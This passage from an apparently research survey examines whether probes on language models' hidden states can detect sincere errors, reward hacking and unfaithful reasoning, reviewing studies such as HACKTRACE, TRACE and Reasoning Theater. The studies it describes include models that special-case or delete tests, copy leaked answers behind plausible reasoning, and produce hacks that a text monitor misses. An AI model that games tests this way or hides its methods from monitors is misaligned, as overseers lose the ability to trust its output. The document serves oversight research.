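Lu designed a test in which the truth and the model's opinion predict opposite results. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered mathematics problems and questions about which actor played a film character. Each model answered every question eight times. For each question that received both right and wrong answers, Lu picked one of each and asked the model in a separate turn whether it believed each answer was correct. Lu kept a pair only if the model gave at least 70% probability to either "yes" or "no" for each answer. Lu took the hidden state from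 the last token of the answer, before the model saw the request for a verdict.

This produces four groups of answers.

| | Model endorses it | Model rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | A | B |
| Wrong answer | C | D |

Truth and the model's opinion agree in groups A and D, so those groups can't show which one a probe tracks. They differ in groups B and C, where a probe should score B higher if it tracks correctness and C higher if it tracks opinion.

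Lu first built a simple correctness probe, without using the model's verdicts, by subtracting the average hidden state of the wrong answers from that of the right ones. For each of the four models, Lu trained the probe on one subject and tested it on the other. In all eight tests, it tended to score the wrong answers in C above the right answers in B, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.87. Its AUROC for correctness on these cases was therefore between 0.13 and 0.43, which is worse than guessing.

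Lu then split the signal into two directions. If each letter stands for the average hidden state of its group, they are

judged = ½[(A − B) + (C − D)]
correct = ½[(A − C) + (B − D)].

The first compares endorsed with rejected answers, giving equal weight to right and wrong ones. The second compares right with wrong answers, giving equal weight to endorsed and rejected ones. Their sum is A − D, so a probe trained to separate right answers the model endorses from wrong answers it rejects mixes the two.

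On the conflict cases in the other subject, the "judged" direction predicted the model's verdict with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.93, while the "correct" direction predicted correctness with AUROCs from 0.17 to 0.44. Lu also tested both directions on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions). In all 16 tests, the "judged" direction scored above 0.5, the level expected from guessing, and the "correct" direction scored below it. Even within a single subject, the "correct" direction beat guessing in only one of eight cases, Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, where it reached 0.69. The gap remained after Lu controlled for answer length and probability, and it did not appear with shuffled labels or random directions.

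It may seem odd that a direction built to represent correctness does worse than chance. The definitions above explain how this can happen. They imply that B − C equals "correct" minus "judged", so the "correct" direction scores B above C by an average of

‖correct‖² − correct · judged.

This is negative if the two directions overlap and the "judged" direction is large enough. So the hidden states may contain information about correctness that a difference of averages can't isolate. A classifier trained on all four groups could learn to cancel the overlap, but Lu did not test one.

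The signal still carried some information about correctness. Lu compared answers to the same question across all four groups and found that both correctness and endorsement raised an answer's score along the "correct" direction, though endorsement had two to four times the effect. Lu's coefficients imply that, among answers the model endorsed, right ones scored above wrong ones by 0.03 to 0.53 standard deviations, and by less than 0.3 in seven of the eight tests. Two bell curves a quarter of a standard deviation apart give an AUROC of about 0.57, so the signal would be very poor at detecting errors the model itself endorses.

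The sample includes only questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, and only verdicts it gives with confidence, so it can't show how common such conflicts are in ordinary use. It does show that models of similar size differ greatly. Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 75% of its wrong mathematics answers, while Llama 3.1 8B endorsed only 23% of its wrong answers but also rejected 59% of its right ones. In this sample, a probe that follows the model's opinion would miss most of Qwen's errors and flag most of Llama's right answers as wrong.

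### What another model could predict

A probe may also measure how hard the question is, more than anything about the particular answer. If so, a probe on a different model's hidden states should work just as well. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems, mainly with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

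For each model, the researchers trained one probe on its own hidden states and others on the hidden states of different models reading the same questions. Every probe predicted whether the first model would answer correctly. If the first model's own hidden states gave better predictions, they would contain what the researchers call privileged knowledge, information about its correctness that an outside observer lacks.

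The full test sets showed no consistent advantage. When the researchers added a 32-billion-parameter model to the comparison, only Gemma 2 9B was reliably easier to predict from its own hidden states on factual questions, by about 0.02 AUROC. No model had a reliable advantage in mathematics.

However, two models are often both right or both wrong, as they were on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. A probe that predicts the outside model's success will therefore usually predict the first model's success too, which could hide any privileged knowledge. Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

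On these questions, probes on the model's own hidden states beat the best outside probe in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, closing about 5% of the gap between the outside probe and a perfect score. The advantage appeared 25% to 40% of the way through the network and grew in later layers, which would fit a signal that comes from recalling the fact. In mathematics, the model's own hidden states had no consistent advantage at any depth.

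The factual result is statistically solid but small. In the comparison that included the larger model, Gemma's advantage on one trivia dataset was 0.034, or 6.8% of the distance from the outside probe's AUROC to a perfect score. This implies an AUROC of about 0.50 for the outside probe and 0.53 for Gemma's own, which reaches about 0.56 at the best layer. The test also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, because anything it detects about its own model's success predicts the wrong outcome for Gemma. So the hidden states contain some information specific to the model, but an overseer would gain little from it.

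These probes used only the question, so they could not detect a mistake in a calculation the model had yet to make. The result therefore doesn't contradict the findings from the mid-solution probes described earlier. The result suggests that a reading taken at the start of a mathematics problem mostly measures difficulty. An overseer could still use such a reading to decide where to look more closely, but it would be the same whether the model went on to answer correctly or incorrectly.

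### Length, format and difficulty

A probe that reads hidden states later in the solution can pick up other clues, since wrong solutions may be longer, end in a different format or come from harder problems. Subhnil and colleagues removed the influence of five such variables from their probe's scores. Its AUROC for detecting wrong answers fell from 0.81 to 0.73 in the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.72 in the 8-billion-parameter model. Those variables account for a little over a quarter of the probe's advantage over guessing. The rest could reflect correctness or the model's own opinion, and the researchers did not separate the two.

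None of their single probes beat a rule based on length at finding the step that ruined a solution. They used their restarts, usually eight or sixteen per point, to identify that step as the first one after which the success rate never rises above 10%. If a model uses a sound approach but then makes a sign error it doesn't recover from, the success rate is high before the error and close to zero afterwards.

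The rule uses only the number of steps, L:

predicted step = f × (L − 1), rounded to a whole number.

The constant f comes from solutions to other problems. The rule works fairly well because solutions tend to fail late. The median failing step is 70% of the way through for the smaller model and 75% for the larger one. The table shows how often each method came within two steps of the failing step.

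| Test | Probe | Length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4B model, 2,289 failures on held-out problems | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| 4B model, separate reference set | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| 8B model, better of two probe versions | 42.9% | 50.3% |

In the first test, the probe did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. The two methods disagreed on about a third of the cases, and in those cases each was right about as often as the other. Averaging five probes improved on the rule by 2.6 percentage points with one training setting, but gave no clear improvement with another. This suggests that the probes find some information about the mistake's location, but too little to direct an overseer to it.

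Subhnil and colleagues mention two problems that may have hurt the probes' performance. In about half of the solutions, the hidden state recorded for the last step came from an earlier one. The labels are also noisy because they depend on a small number of restarts. A probe without these problems might do better. For now, an overseer can't tell from a high reading on a long solution whether the probe has responded to a mistake or to something that merely accompanies mistakes.

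### Tasks that need more steps

Researchers can avoid some of these complications by writing true and false statements themselves and looking for a "truth direction", a line through the hidden states that separates the two. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) did this for four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using nine tasks that require different numbers of steps.

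Probes separated true from false almost perfectly for simple statements that placed a city in a country, denied that a city was in a country, or combined two such facts, but the results depended on the layer. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on affirmative statements got negated ones almost exactly backwards, so it must have relied on something in the wording. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

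Probes did worse on statements about how many cities on a list were in a certain country. With only two cities, a model can check each one instead of counting, and a probe trained on such statements had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the first probe missed information that was present. Arithmetic gave similar results. A probe trained on sums with one operation had an AUROC of 0.96 on facts about cities but did much worse on sums with two operations. A probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

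Poulis and colleagues also found that putting the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the original one. A probe trained on one prompt may therefore not work on another, even if the model and the facts are the same.

Harder statements were also longer, so length may explain part of the decline. The researchers did not record what the models would have answered, which leaves two explanations for the weak results on three-step arithmetic. The models may not have represented whether the statements were true, or they may have represented it in a form that a linear probe can't read. In the first case, a more complex probe would not help.

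### Evidence that the signal is real

Probes sometimes work well on subjects they were not trained on, which is hard to explain by quirks of one dataset. In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded the hidden state at the end of a question, before the model had written anything. They averaged the states for questions the model went on to get right and subtracted the average for those it got wrong. They computed this direction from trivia questions alone, then tested it on five other datasets with six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters.

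They compared it with a classifier that used a separate OpenAI model's numerical summary of the question's text, and with the confidence each model stated when asked. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

| Test questions | Probe direction | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (used for training) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
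| Cities and countries | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| School word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

The text classifier was usually better on trivia, but the probe direction transferred better to other factual questions and to simple sums. The probe direction needed only about 160 examples for a robust result, and 2,560 worked as well as the full training set of more than 48,000. None of the methods worked well on word problems, where success depends on several steps of reasoning.

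This is good evidence that the hidden states contain more than the topic and wording of the question. It is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a text summary is an easier baseline to beat than the one Ashuach and colleagues used, the hidden states of another capable model. It also doesn't show whether the signal tracks the truth or the model's opinion. When a model wrote "I don't know", the question usually had a very low score, and Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the direction may represent confidence. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers said the writer A. A. Milne was born in 1892 rather than 1882, which is the kind of error an overseer would want to be warned about.

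Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to remove surface clues from the training labels. They added the word "True" or "False" after each of the model's answers and trained a probe to detect whether that word was accurate. A wrong answer followed by "False" therefore counts as accurate, just as a right answer followed by "True" does. Each kind of answer appears equally often with each word, so neither the answer's length or style nor the added word alone can predict the label.

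They trained these probes on trivia and tested them on two other sets of factual questions, HaluEval and PopQA. PopQA's questions are about obscure subjects. The table compares the probes' AUROCs with those of ordinary probes trained to label answers right or wrong.

| Model | HaluEval, balanced | HaluEval, ordinary | PopQA, balanced | PopQA, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
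| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The balanced probes did better in five of the six tests. On the original trivia, the ordinary probes did better for Gemma and Llama, as expected if they had learned clues specific to that dataset. But the two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

Balancing the labels may not remove surface clues completely, either. Suppose that long answers are usually wrong. A probe could still use length by learning that "False" is accurate after a long answer and "True" after a short one. A linear probe can't easily combine length and label in this way, but the small neural networks that produced these scores can, and Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge the possibility. The results from their best linear probes are therefore less likely to depend on surface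 clues. On HaluEval, one standard type of linear probe reached 0.70 for Gemma, 0.63 for Llama and 0.64 for Qwen, so some of the signal probably isn't a surface clue.

The signal could still track the model's opinion. If a model is convinced of a wrong answer, the word "True" after that answer will match the model's opinion, and the balanced labels do not distinguish that match from accuracy. The transfer results are compatible with Lu's, because the "judged" direction also transferred well between subjects.

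### What would settle it

A decisive test would use held-out answers for which the truth, the model's stated verdict and the surface features all vary independently. If each has two values, there are eight groups, twice as many as in Lu's design. The truth would have to come from an outside source, such as an exact calculation or a reference work. The model would give its verdict in a separate conversation after answering. A classifier could predict correctness from the surface features (length, format and wording), and the test would include many cases in which that prediction is wrong. Questions that one model gets right and a similar model gets wrong would help control for difficulty.

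For sincere errors, the most important test is whether a probe can separate right from wrong among answers the model endorses, including when surface features suggest the opposite. Detecting an AUROC of 0.6 in that group with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes roughly 130 right and 130 wrong answers. Those are easy to collect for a model like Gemma, which endorsed about two-thirds of its errors. Right answers that a model rejects can be much rarer. In one of Lu's checks on exam questions, two of the models had only 13 and 4 of them.

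The test should also include probes trained to cancel out the model's opinion, since a simple difference of averages may understate what the hidden states contain. If even those probes score close to 0.5 among answers the model endorses, the signal would reveal only the model's opinion, though without relying on what the model writes. That could still expose a model whose output conflicts with its opinion, as might happen when it cheats.

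## Does reward hacking show up in internal signals?

Reward hacking may be easier to detect than unintentional errors, because the model's hidden states may represent that its program doesn't solve the task. An overseer could then detect that from the hidden states even when the tests pass. But they might instead represent that the program will earn the reward, and a probe could easily detect one rather than the other.

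### Solving the task and earning the reward

Suppose a developer asks for a function that adds up the prime numbers below n, and the only test checks that it returns 17 for n = 10 (2 + 3 + 5 + 7). The model writes a function that returns 17 if n is 10 and 0 otherwise. This earns the full reward, although the function is wrong for almost every other number. A signal that tracks whether the program solves the task should be low here, while a signal that tracks whether it will be rewarded should be high. The table compares this program with three others.

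| Program | "Solves the task" | "Will be rewarded" |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up the primes correctly | high | high |
| Returns 17 for n = 10 and 0 otherwise | low | high |
| Tries to add up the primes but counts 9 as one | low | low |
| Adds up the primes correctly, but the test wrongly expects 18 | high | low |

Before the test runs, an overseer would need both signals to distinguish the cheat from an honest success and an honest mistake. Once the test has run, the overseer knows the reward and needs only the first signal.

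Training on rewards may blend a model's internal signals for whether a program is correct and whether it will pass the tests. The test result is the only feedback the model gets, and on most problems correct programs pass and wrong ones fail. Where the tests have a loophole, the reward reinforces special-casing them just as it would a real solution. A signal that once tracked correctness could therefore come to track passing. Training a probe on labels taken from test results can cause the same confusion.

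No published experiment seems to have trained a probe for each signal and compared the two on hacked solutions. Most studies train probes to recognise hacking. These probes can show that hacking is detectable in the hidden states, but not whether the model represents its solution as wrong.

### A monitor trained on two versions of a model

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, from March 2026, studies three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned one version of each model on School of Reward Hacks, a collection of responses that exploit weaknesses in how they are scored, and another on ordinary instructions. They converted the hidden states of the last four layers into sparse features, of which only a few are active at a time, and trained a linear classifier on these features to tell which version had produced each token.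 The monitor flags a response if the classifier's probabilities average at least 0.5 over its tokens.

The researchers then tested the monitor on versions it had not seen, whose training data contained 5% to 90% hacking examples. GPT-4o judged which answers were hacks. The researchers compared its judgements with the monitor's using the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of flagged answers that are hacks and R is the share of hacks that the monitor flags.

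| Hacking examples in training | Falcon3-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

These F1 scores are high (0.76 to 0.96), but F1 depends on how common hacks are. If 80% of a model's answers are hacks, a monitor that flags every answer gets an F1 of 0.89.

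It is also unclear whether the classifier detects hacking or only which fine-tuning a model has had. Its training labels marked every token from the hacking version as hacking, including tokens in honest answers. The two sets of training data differ in other ways, so the classifier could have learned to recognise their style or subject matter. The monitor's average score rose with the share of hacking examples, but that would happen whichever of the two the classifier detects.

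The comparison with GPT-4o is better evidence. Each mixed version has a single set of weights, so a monitor that detected only the fine-tuning would tend to give all of that version's answers similar scores. Such a monitor could still get a high F1 on a version that hacks most of the time. A clearer test would compare hacked and honest answers from the same version to the same prompt.

The same doubt applies to the results on timing, which may show when a model moves towards a hack or only when the effects of its fine-tuning are most visible. When the models reasoned in writing, Llama's score was highest early and then fell, while Qwen's rose towards the end. Falcon's rose late if it had been trained on few hacking examples and was more even if it had been trained on many. These patterns held for reasoning of 64 to 512 tokens, so an overseer would have to decide for each model when to read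 the signal.

### Labels for what the model did

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by labelling what a single model did. They collected about 174,000 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems, with up to three turns per attempt and test results after each turn. On some problems the model could edit the test file, and on others only its own program. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged from the final files whether Qwen had taken a shortcut, such as deleting a test or printing the expected outputs. Jiang and colleagues computed the AUROC separately for each problem and averaged the results, so a monitor couldn't score well only by recognising problems where cheating was likely.

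The best monitor that used only the hidden states computed while the model wrote its code averaged the eight highest token scores in the last turn. It reached an AUROC of 0.987, and 0.949 by three-quarters of the way through the turn. But a classifier that used only 22 simple features of the final files reached 0.985. The file features did slightly better when the model could edit the tests (0.991 against 0.981), and the hidden states did better when it could not (0.997 against 0.973). Combining both kinds of evidence raised the AUROC to 0.997.

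Jiang and colleagues also distinguished attempted shortcuts from successful ones, which passed the visible tests but failed a hidden set. Of these experiments, theirs comes closest to separating the two signals. The table shows the results for two ways of reading the hidden states on problems with editable tests.

| Monitor | Trained to detect | AUROC for attempts | AUROC for successes |
|---|---|---|---|
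| Highest token scores | attempts | 0.981 | 0.721 |
| Highest token scores | successes | 0.650 | 0.968 |
| Pooled hidden states | attempts | 0.962 | 0.752 |
| Pooled hidden states | successes | 0.303 | 0.987 |

An AUROC of 0.303 means the monitor usually ranked attempted shortcuts below honest work. Only 333 of the 2,478 attempts in this test set succeeded, and a monitor trained on successes learns to treat failed attempts as harmless.

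So the hidden states contain information on both whether the model is taking a shortcut and whether the shortcut works, and the labels determine which one a probe detects. The evidence on successful shortcuts is limited because three problems supplied 80% of them. Neither kind of monitor estimates whether an honest program is correct, so the question about a correctness signal remains open.

Jiang and colleagues' original prompts encouraged the model to pass the tests "by any means necessary". When they removed this encouragement and kept the tests read-only, the model took a shortcut in only 37 of 4,000 attempts. Using a threshold fixed earlier, the monitor caught 73% of these shortcuts and wrongly flagged about 0.1% of the honest attempts. Roughly 27 of 31 alarms were therefore correct, which is very good for such rare behaviour, although the 37 shortcuts came from only ten problems. On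 a different set of programming tasks, the same monitor's AUROC fell to 0.634, while another way of reading the hidden states reached 0.917.

### Preparing a monitor before the hacking starts

An overseer would ideally have a monitor ready before a model learns to hack. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, tried this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that rarely hacked at first. They had another model write solutions to programming problems. Some solutions used an exploit, some considered one and rejected it, and some never mentioned one. They then ran these texts through GPT-OSS-20B and trained a monitor on the resulting hidden states. Without the rejected exploits, the monitor could have learned to flag any mention of cheating.

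They then applied the unchanged monitor to a version of GPT-OSS-20B that often hacked after reinforcement learning. One of its exploits was to return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the expected answer succeeds. The monitor distinguished hacking tokens from others with an AUROC of 0.995. Among 553 responses, it flagged every hacked one and raised 14 false alarms. Ten of the 14 contained passages about exploits, including one response that settled on an exploit in its reasoning but ended before writing any code.

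This is strong evidence that a monitor built from written examples can recognise hacks that the model later produces. But Ustaomeroglu and Qu identified the hacked responses with rules that looked for known exploits in the final answer, so a simple program could find every hack in the test without the hidden states. The monitor's main advantage over such a program would be speed. In a related analysis without hacking labels, the model's internal state began to shift towards patterns typical of hacking shortly before the first hacking passage.

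Monitors can do much worse when the output is harder to check. In one of Wong and colleagues' environments, Qwen3-4B earned rewards for detailed, accurate biographies and learned to add many invented facts. A probe that caught 68% of the bad cases in its own training data caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged. The probe's outputs also influenced the model's training, which may explain part of the drop. Still, an overseer would most want a probe for this kind of task, because checking every fact in a biography takes much longer than running a program.

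### When the written reasoning looks innocent

A probe is more valuable if it catches hacks that a reader of the reasoning misses. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, describes models whose reasoning had stopped revealing their hacks to a text monitor. Linear probes on the hidden states of the reasoning tokens still flagged most of the hacks. The study used two environments, one with basic programming problems that had honest solutions and another where the model could earn the reward only by hacking.

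These probes evidently used information that the text monitor missed. But an overseer also needs to know how often the probes flag responses that aren't hacks, since a probe that flags everything has perfect recall. In the second environment, every rewarded response was a hack, so a probe that predicted reward would have worked just as well as one that detected hacking.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, built a detector tied more closely to the meaning of a hack, because they used no examples of code. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about gaming a measure and used 60 to find a direction in the hidden states. In one pair, the first speaker closes support tickets without fixing anything because the metric counts closed tickets, and the second fixes the underlying problem. Subtracting the average hidden state of the second speakers' sentences from that of the first speakers'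 sentences gives a "shortcut direction". Wu and Tang used the same method to find directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated.

They then trained two models with 3 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems and let them rewrite the function that runs the tests. As hacking became more common, the scores along the shortcut direction rose, and hacked attempts scored higher than honest ones. When the models could not change the tests, the scores stayed flat. The deception scores rose only slightly, and the evaluation scores rose moderately in one model and hardly at all in the other. Training barely changed the directions themselves. The cosine similarity between the original and trained models' directions was at least 0.99.

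The shortcut direction's sentence pairs contrast earning a reward with doing the task, so it might capture the combination of an unsolved task and a likely reward that marks a special-cased test. It might also respond only to the text of a rewritten test function, and Wu and Tang didn't compare it with a check for that text.

The training runs contain cases that could help show what the direction represents. In the first ten or so steps, the models often rewrote the tests but included checks that their own programs failed. Later they replaced the tests with a line that printed a success message. The early failures should score about as high as the later successes if the direction represents the attempt to cheat, but lower if it represents expected reward.

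### When reading the output is enough

A small 2026 experiment shows how a nearly perfect probe can be useless. A researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to do arithmetic with a faulty checker that also accepted the answer obtained by reading every minus sign as a plus. For 25 − 12 − 18, it accepted 55 as well as −5. The model never learned to exploit this fault on its own, so the researcher put the wrong answer in the prompt as a hint, added an example that copied the hint, and made the problems longer. Within about five training steps, the model was copying the hint every time.

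A probe on the output's hidden states separated hacked from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.998. But plain string matching between the answer and the hint classified every answer correctly. The size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98, because adding numbers instead of subtracting them makes the result larger.

The probe gave no useful early warning either. At the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the probe's AUROC was 0.565, close to chance. It reached 0.996 after the first few tokens of output, but a hacked response was only a few tokens long, so by then the model had already given its answer.

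The researcher next tried to produce a disguised hack, in which the model writes plausible steps and then copies the hint, by requiring at least four lines of working. The model went back to doing the arithmetic instead, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces, and this model apparently never faked its working.

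The experiment was too small to show whether training produces only obvious hacks. It used one model with 0.5 billion parameters, one artificial task and single training runs. String matching worked because the researcher had planted the loophole and knew what to look for. An overseer who did not know about the loophole could still recompute the sums, but many tasks have no such check. Still, the result means that every study of a hacking probe should compare the probe with the best available check of the output, as Jiang and colleagues' study did.

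### Measuring how early the reward is available

Somewhat larger models do learn disguised hacks. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on math problems with loopholes. In one version, each prompt contained the correct answer disguised as the problem's ID number. The models learned to copy the answer while writing reasoning that looked like an ordinary solution. In another version, the checker accepted any negative number, and some models kept their usual reasoning but put a minus sign in front of the answer.

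Wang and colleagues' detection method, TRACE, was part of the 2026 ICLR conference and needs no probe. It assumes that exploiting a loophole takes less effort than solving the problem. The method works as follows:

1. Cut off the model's written reasoning after a certain fraction.
2. Force the model to answer immediately, several times if answers vary.
3. Record how often these answers earn the reward, using the same flawed checker as in training.
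4. Repeat this at different fractions and compute the area under the curve.

If r(t) is the average reward when the model has only the first fraction t of its reasoning, the score is

TRACE = ∫₀¹ r(t) dt.

A model that copies a leaked answer might earn the reward 90% of the time no matter where its reasoning stops, which gives it a score of 0.9. A model that solves the problem without the leaked answer might succeed 10% of the time when stopped in the first four-fifths of its reasoning and 90% of the time when stopped in the last fifth, for a score of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. TRACE flags a response if its score is above the model's average score before reinforcement learning.

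Wang and colleagues identified the actual hacks by replacing the leaked answer with a wrong one and checking whether the model then failed. For faulty checkers, they regraded the same response with a sound checker. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model and leaked answers, TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1 in mathematics, compared with about 0.7 for a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6, while a 32-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning scored below 0.1.

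Unlike a probe, TRACE doesn't need access to hidden states or labelled examples of hacking, and it can expose loopholes that nobody knew about. When Wang and colleagues grouped responses by their TRACE scores and had a language model compare the groups, the comparison revealed the leaked ID numbers. But TRACE takes more compute, because the model must generate new answers at every cut-off point (five at each in mathematics), whereas a probe reuses existing hidden states.

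TRACE also measures only how early in the reasoning a model can get the reward, and a model can get it early without hacking. The problem may be easy, or the model may keep rechecking an answer that is already right, as Zhang and colleagues' reasoning models did. On multiple-choice questions, a model can often guess the answer without reasoning. And when a small coding model learned to skip its reasoning entirely, TRACE had no reasoning to cut, though a probe could still have read the model's hidden states.

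*Self-Commitment Latency* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how early the model settles on its own final answer, which removes the need for a reward. In a 3-billion-parameter model, this measure distinguished prompts with an answer hint from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.878, but the model had not learned to hack through training. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) describes a method that calculates how training on each response would change the model and groups similar responses. A person then inspects a few from each group.

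### The missing experiment

To test whether probes add anything, researchers would need hacks that the output doesn't reveal, that arise in ordinary training, and that have known labels. Most of the hacks in the probe studies fail at least one of these conditions. Jiang and colleagues elicited most of their hacks with prompts, the March study taught hacks through examples, and the hacks in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's study were visible in the final code. The hacks in Wang and colleagues' mathematics models come closest to meeting all three conditions. They were produced by reinforcement learning, they don't show in the written reasoning, and changing the hint or the checker exposes them. But the loopholes were planted, and Wang and colleagues didn't test probes.

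A researcher could train one probe on these models to predict whether an answer is correct and another to predict whether it will be rewarded. The training data would need cases where correctness and reward differ, including correct answers that a faulty test rejects. Jiang and colleagues already have a set of programming problems with such tests. The researcher would then evaluate both probes on hacks that were not in the training data, at a fixed false-alarm rate, and compare them with the best check of the output.

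A working correctness probe should give low scores to the answers with an added minus sign, while the reward probe should give them high scores. If both scores are high, training has probably blended the two signals, and a self-verification signal would not reveal the hack. An overseer would then need a probe trained on examples of hacking to detect it directly.

Copying from leaked answers is harder to detect. A model that copies one gives the right answer and earns the reward, so even a perfect correctness probe should give it a high score. Detecting the copying would take a signal that shows whether the written reasoning produced the answer.

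## Does unfaithful reasoning show up in internal signals?

A model that copies a leaked answer and then writes a derivation has its answer before the derivation starts. If a probe can predict that answer from the model's internal signals, an overseer can compare the prediction with the text. When the probe predicts the final answer with high confidence but the text still reads as if the model were weighing its options, the text does not match the model's computation. This test needs a probe that predicts which answer the model will give, right or wrong, rather than a correctness probe.

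### An answer before the reasoning

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, ran this test on two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They used a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions, which mostly test recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps. Every question has four options. At many points in the reasoning, they estimated the model's final choice in three ways:

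1. A probe predicted it from the hidden states so far.
2. The researchers cut off the reasoning and forced the model to answer immediately.
3. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and predicted the choice, or gave no prediction if the text showed no clear leaning.

A linear probe on single tokens was right only 32% of the time for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU. The researchers therefore used a probe that learns which earlier tokens matter most and combines their hidden states. Averaged over all points in the reasoning, it was right 88% of the time.

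On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers often matched the final choice from the start, while the text monitor did so only later. To measure this gap, Boppana and colleagues compared how fast each method's accuracy rose during the reasoning. A difference near zero means the text reveals the answer about as fast as the model arrives at it.

| Model and questions | Probe against text monitor | Forced answer against text monitor |
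|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

DeepSeek-R1 seems to settle on an answer early for easy questions and to reason its way to one for hard questions. The contrast is weaker for GPT-OSS, whose gap on the hard questions was still about half as large as on the easy ones. Difficulty also depends on the model. In smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, the probe's average accuracy on MMLU rose from 55% at 1.5 billion parameters to 73% at 32 billion, so a small model may need to reason through a question that a large one answers from memory.

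The early gap comes partly from the monitor's instructions, which were not to solve the question and to withhold a prediction rather than guess too soon. An overseer who answered an easy question could often have predicted the model's choice without reading any of its reasoning.

Boppana and colleagues also looked at points where the text changes course, with phrases such as "wait" or "I see now". In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU solutions, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These solutions had 0.020 changes of course per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. The abstract's claim that such changes occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large belief shifts is too strong for a twofold difference. The changes also did not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's prediction. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 changed course about twice as often in the ten steps after a shift,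 but this did not hold on GPQA, and the results varied with the length of the window. A "wait" is therefore modest evidence that the model was unsure at some point, but it doesn't reliably show when.

A confident probe can be used to stop the reasoning early, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, and this probe can also supply the answer. The abstract reports savings of up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA at similar accuracy, but the saving depends on the confidence required. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, a summary from the company where most of the researchers work, reports that stopping DeepSeek-R1 at 95% confidence saved 68% of tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of its accuracy. On GPQA, it saved 33% with no loss of accuracy. GPT-OSS used 61% fewer tokens on MMLU and kept 95% of its accuracy, and used 26% fewer on GPQA and kept 98%.

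### Why early commitment is not deception

Although the researchers call this kind of reasoning "performative", Goodfire rejects the idea that it is a pretence, and there are good reasons to agree. Training rewards a model mainly for right answers, so announcing an answer early or stopping earns it little extra reward. If only accuracy counts, it makes sense to recheck an answer that is 95% likely to be right. The early-exit results support this, because DeepSeek-R1 lost about 3% of its right answers on MMLU when it was stopped early.

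A probe's reading can also change after reaching high confidence. On one question about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in option B. At step 38, the model identified the question as being about Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to option C. An overseer who had treated the first reading as final would have dismissed the most useful part of the reasoning as being for show.

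Early commitment, like a high TRACE score, can have a harmless cause, such as an easy question. An overseer needs evidence of how the model got its answer to tell whether the model remembered it or copied it.

### Comparing a circuit with the written reasoning

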